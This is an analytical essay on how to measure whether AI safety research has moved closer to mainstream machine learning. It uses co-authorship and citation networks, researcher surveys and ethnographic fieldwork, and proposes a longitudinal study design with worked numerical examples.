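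The size of a field affects all these measures. Suppose safety authors hold 1% of all co-authorship ties in AI research, if each tie is counted once for each author, and everyone chooses co-authors at random. Then 99% of safety authors' ties go to outsiders, and 1% of everyone else's ties go to safety authors. If safety's share grows to 8% and people still choose at random, the figures become 92% and 8%. Safety then looks slightly more inward-looking, and the rest of AI looks eight times as open to safety authors, although nobody's preferences have changed.

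### Do more ties mean a narrower gap?

Someone who sees more citations and joint papers between the communities, and concludes that the gap has narrowed, is assuming that:

1. a citation or joint paper shows that one group values the other's work;
2. people who have more contact come to share standards and priorities;
3. a rise in the field's average means that the people who used to be separate have become less so.

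Citations don't always show that a researcher values a work. A 2025 paper quoted in Transformer compares studies of scheming by AI systems with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, and warns that worried researchers may read too much into their results. A critique like this has to cite the studies it criticises, so it adds ties to the network. Critiques also add ties between safety and ethics. For example, Silva and Oduro cite Anthropic's alignment team and the evaluation group METR in a paper that links the safety movement to eugenics.

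Other citations are ceremonial, made because readers expect them. Mosbach and colleagues found that highly influential NLP papers outside interpretability often cited interpretability findings without being driven by them. If mainstream ML papers began to cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* only in their opening sentence, its citation count would rise a lot, but the research in those papers might not change at all.

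People may also write together because each has something the other needs. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced models. Suppose a university group wants to test its method on an unreleased model, and a company employee runs the experiments in return for co-authorship. The paper links the two institutions, but neither side has to trust the other's judgement about which risks matter. Some of these arrangements lead to lasting collaboration, which we could look for by checking whether the same people write together again once the academics no longer need the access.

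More contact between two fields doesn't necessarily bring agreement. In Mosbach and colleagues' survey of the NLP community, interpretability researchers rated their field's contribution to progress in NLP lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these specialists may know the field better, including both its ordinary papers and its famous ones. ML researchers who read more safety papers could likewise form a lower opinion of them.

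### How newcomers change the average

The assumption about averages is likely to fail when a field grows quickly. Suppose AI safety begins with a core of 100 authors who have ten ties each, and 10% of those ties are to ML researchers outside safety. Then 900 newcomers arrive, also with ten ties each, and half of those ties are to outside ML researchers. The core has 100 outside ties out of 1,000, and the newcomers have 4,500 out of 9,000. The share of the field's ties that lead outside has risen from 10% to 46%, although the core hasn't changed.

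In general, if the core's outward share goes from c₁ to c₂, newcomers have an outward share of n, and they hold a fraction w of all ties, then

change in the field's outward share = (c₂ − c₁) + w(n − c₂)

The term c₂ − c₁ is the change among the original authors, and the rest comes from newcomers with different habits. Here the original authors contribute nothing and the newcomers contribute 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.36, or 36 percentage points.

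The core could even withdraw from ML without much effect on the total.

| Situation | Core's outward share | Newcomers' outward share | Whole field's outward share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomers arrive | 10% | – | 10% |
| Core stays the same | 10% | 50% | 46% |
| Core halves its outside ties | 5% | 50% | 45.5% |
| Core has no outside ties left | 0% | 50% | 45% |

A researcher who looked only at the last column would report a large narrowing in every case. Following the same 100 authors over time would show what had happened to them.

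We would also need to know whether the newcomers write with the core. If the core's other 900 ties are all to one another, no newcomer has written with a core author, and the field consists of two separate communities with the same name. This is worth checking because, in the real data, the share of safety papers at the main ML conferences with a link to a safety organisation or funder has fallen as the number of safety papers has grown.

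The newcomers' ties still matter. The 46% is the right number for judging whether problems such as interpretability get attention from mainstream ML, but not for judging whether the people who built the safety community have become less isolated.

### Do few ties mean hostility?

Some people infer mutual dislike from a lack of joint papers or citations. This assumes that the two groups had the opportunity and a reason to work together, and chose not to out of hostility.

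Researchers often lack the opportunity to collaborate. Two people may live on different continents, or one may work for a company that restricts what she can publish. Many pairs of researchers also have no reason to work together. NLP papers cite computer vision papers far less than chance would predict, though hardly anyone considers the two fields hostile to each other. A theorist who studies how ideal agents make decisions may likewise have little use for a paper on image segmentation.

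Even a deliberate choice needn't be hostile. Altair preferred people he knew because it saved him time, and the reasons Krueger reports for avoiding ML venues were mostly about convenience. Researchers within one community can also disagree sharply. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided".

There is some contempt, though. Krueger wrote that certain claims on LessWrong lead established academics to think its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little and feel very sure of themselves. An academic who thinks this would probably avoid working with people from the forum, and the records would look the same as if she had never heard of it.

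### What fieldwork and interviews add

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's habits directly by examining its forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had formed a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

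In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community, work she described in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Many members had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Above all, they seemed to want a community where they could discuss these ideas without stigma and be taken seriously. A co-authorship network couldn't provide this evidence about trust and recognition.

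According to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, the team also studied how people who work on alignment do their jobs. Ahmed said the team asked people how they knew they were getting closer to their goal, which is nearly the same as asking what they accept as evidence.

These findings fit the network studies better than they might seem to. Ahmed and colleagues found that members of the community had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. This spread may help explain why *What holds AI safety together* found so little separation between types of institution.

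The recent growth of safety research at conferences is harder to reconcile with Ahmed's account. She told Overthink that some academic computer scientists worked on safety but that it wasn't mainstream. That was probably fair when the fieldwork began, before most of that growth, and many authors who have arrived since may have little to do with the community she describes.

The team's starting point probably made the community look more distinct. They began with the FTX Future Fund, which supported effective altruist causes, so they were likely to meet the safety researchers closest to that movement. Because they chose not to study other communities in depth, we can't tell from their work whether ML researchers rely less on personal trust or just trust different people. Ahmed is openly sceptical of the community's claims, though she called most of the people she interviewed "very earnest".

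Transformer's interviews from late 2025 describe the same close personal ties that Ahmed does, and suggest that safety was by then gaining ground in computer science departments. Both accounts help explain why people do or don't work together, but they can't show how common each reason is.

### What ML researchers think of safety

Surveys can measure attitudes across a larger group. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI venues how much society should prioritise safety research. The share who wanted it prioritised more was 49% of 167 respondents in 2016, 68% of 263 in 2022 and 70% of 1,329 in October 2023. The rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be sampling error, but the change from 2022 to 2023 is within the margin of error.

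This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most academics dismissed the whole subject until recently. But Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, which would include work on misinformation or biased hiring systems. A respondent could want more of that and still have a low opinion of LessWrong. In 2023, 55% also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, though some may have been thinking of the general public.

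Another question, closer to the safety community's own concerns, summarized Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may give you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Someone with these views may never write or cite a safety paper, so her publications would make the cultural gap look wider than it is.

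Support for safety research rose before 2022, but safety's share of conference papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024. Perhaps many researchers were already sympathetic and began to work on safety only when language models gave them something to experiment on. The surveys can't confirm this, because each one sampled different people. The number of ML authors also grew greatly over these years, so newcomers could have raised average support without anyone changing their mind.

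*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers with other AI experts by asking them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
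|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
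| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups differ most on how serious and how near the danger is. They hardly differ on whether safety work is a waste of time, and people in industry most firmly rejected the idea that it is. The disagreement seems to be about which problems matter, with little sign of hostility.

The sample is very small, however. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was based. People who find safety research silly may also have been less likely to answer. AI has advanced so quickly since the survey that academics would probably now give different answers about how far away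 AGI is.

Field's data also suggest that unfamiliarity with safety concepts could explain missing ties. Among academics, 70% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Field infers that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. That may help, but the correlation could also exist because people who are already worried read more about safety.

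### A study that could measure narrowing

A study of whether the gap has narrowed would need to follow the same people over time and combine their publications with evidence about what they think. It would start with everyone who wrote about AI safety between 2012 and 2015 and track them until 2026, including those who moved to companies or stopped publishing. It would track later entrants in separate groups, such as 2016 to 2019 and 2020 to 2022. It would collect everything they all wrote, not only their safety papers.

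The researchers should repeat the analysis with several definitions of safety. One could include only work on loss of control, another could add robustness and interpretability, and a third could use employers and funders instead of topics. Under each definition, a mainstream co-author would be someone who had published in ML but had no safety papers before the joint one. Otherwise, the joint paper could cause a mainstream researcher to be classified as a safety researcher, and the tie between the two fields would not be counted.

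The meaning of a rise in safety authors' mainstream co-authorship depends on the comparison group. Researchers could choose other ML specialties of similar size and growth, such as privacy or causal inference, and match each safety author with someone who started publishing in the same year, worked for a similar employer in the same region, and wrote about as many papers. Suppose the safety authors' share of mainstream co-authors rises from 20% to 35%, while the matched authors' share of co-authors outside their own specialty rises from 40% to 52%. The safety authors' 15-point rise is then only three points more than we would expect from changes that affected both groups.

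Publication databases miss some work, so the study should include forum posts and report results with and without them. It should also record the purpose of each citation. Mosbach and colleagues used automatic labels for whether a paper cites another for background, to use its methods or to compare results. These labels don't identify criticism, so two people would have to read a sample of the citing sentences, without seeing the authors' names, and decide whether each one builds on the cited work, criticises it or mentions it in passing. With 400 citations in each direction and period, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

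Publications would still reveal little about trust. *Studying People to Study AI* combined a survey with interviews, and a similar approach would work here. Researchers could ask each person whose opinion they would want on a surprising result, what evidence would change their mind about a risk, which problem they would give to a talented student, and where they would most like to publish their next paper. The survey could measure change only from now on, because it could not collect answers from 2012.

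The researchers should also say in advance how they will interpret the results, as Navaie did by registering a protocol for a larger study of alignment papers. They might count a difference of ten percentage points from the matched authors as meaningful, though any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The original authors gain mainstream co-authors faster than the matched authors, and both sides build on each other's work more | The original community has moved closer to mainstream ML |
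| Only people who entered later have more mainstream co-authors | The field has mixed, but the original community remains separate |
| Ties grow no faster than among the matched authors | Collaboration has changed throughout ML, with no narrowing specific to safety |
| Citations increase, but mostly as criticism or passing mentions | Awareness has grown without much sign of agreement |
| The original authors lose mainstream co-authors relative to the matched authors | The original community has become more separate |

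In later rounds of the survey, answers that became more alike would count towards a narrower cultural gap even if co-authorship stayed the same.

The main practical problem is that few people worked on AI safety in 2012. If the original group has 40 members, and the changes in their outward shares have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the margin of error for the average change is about nine points, so only a large shift would be detectable. But the researchers could interview most of a group that small and ask members why they started or stopped writing with people in mainstream ML.
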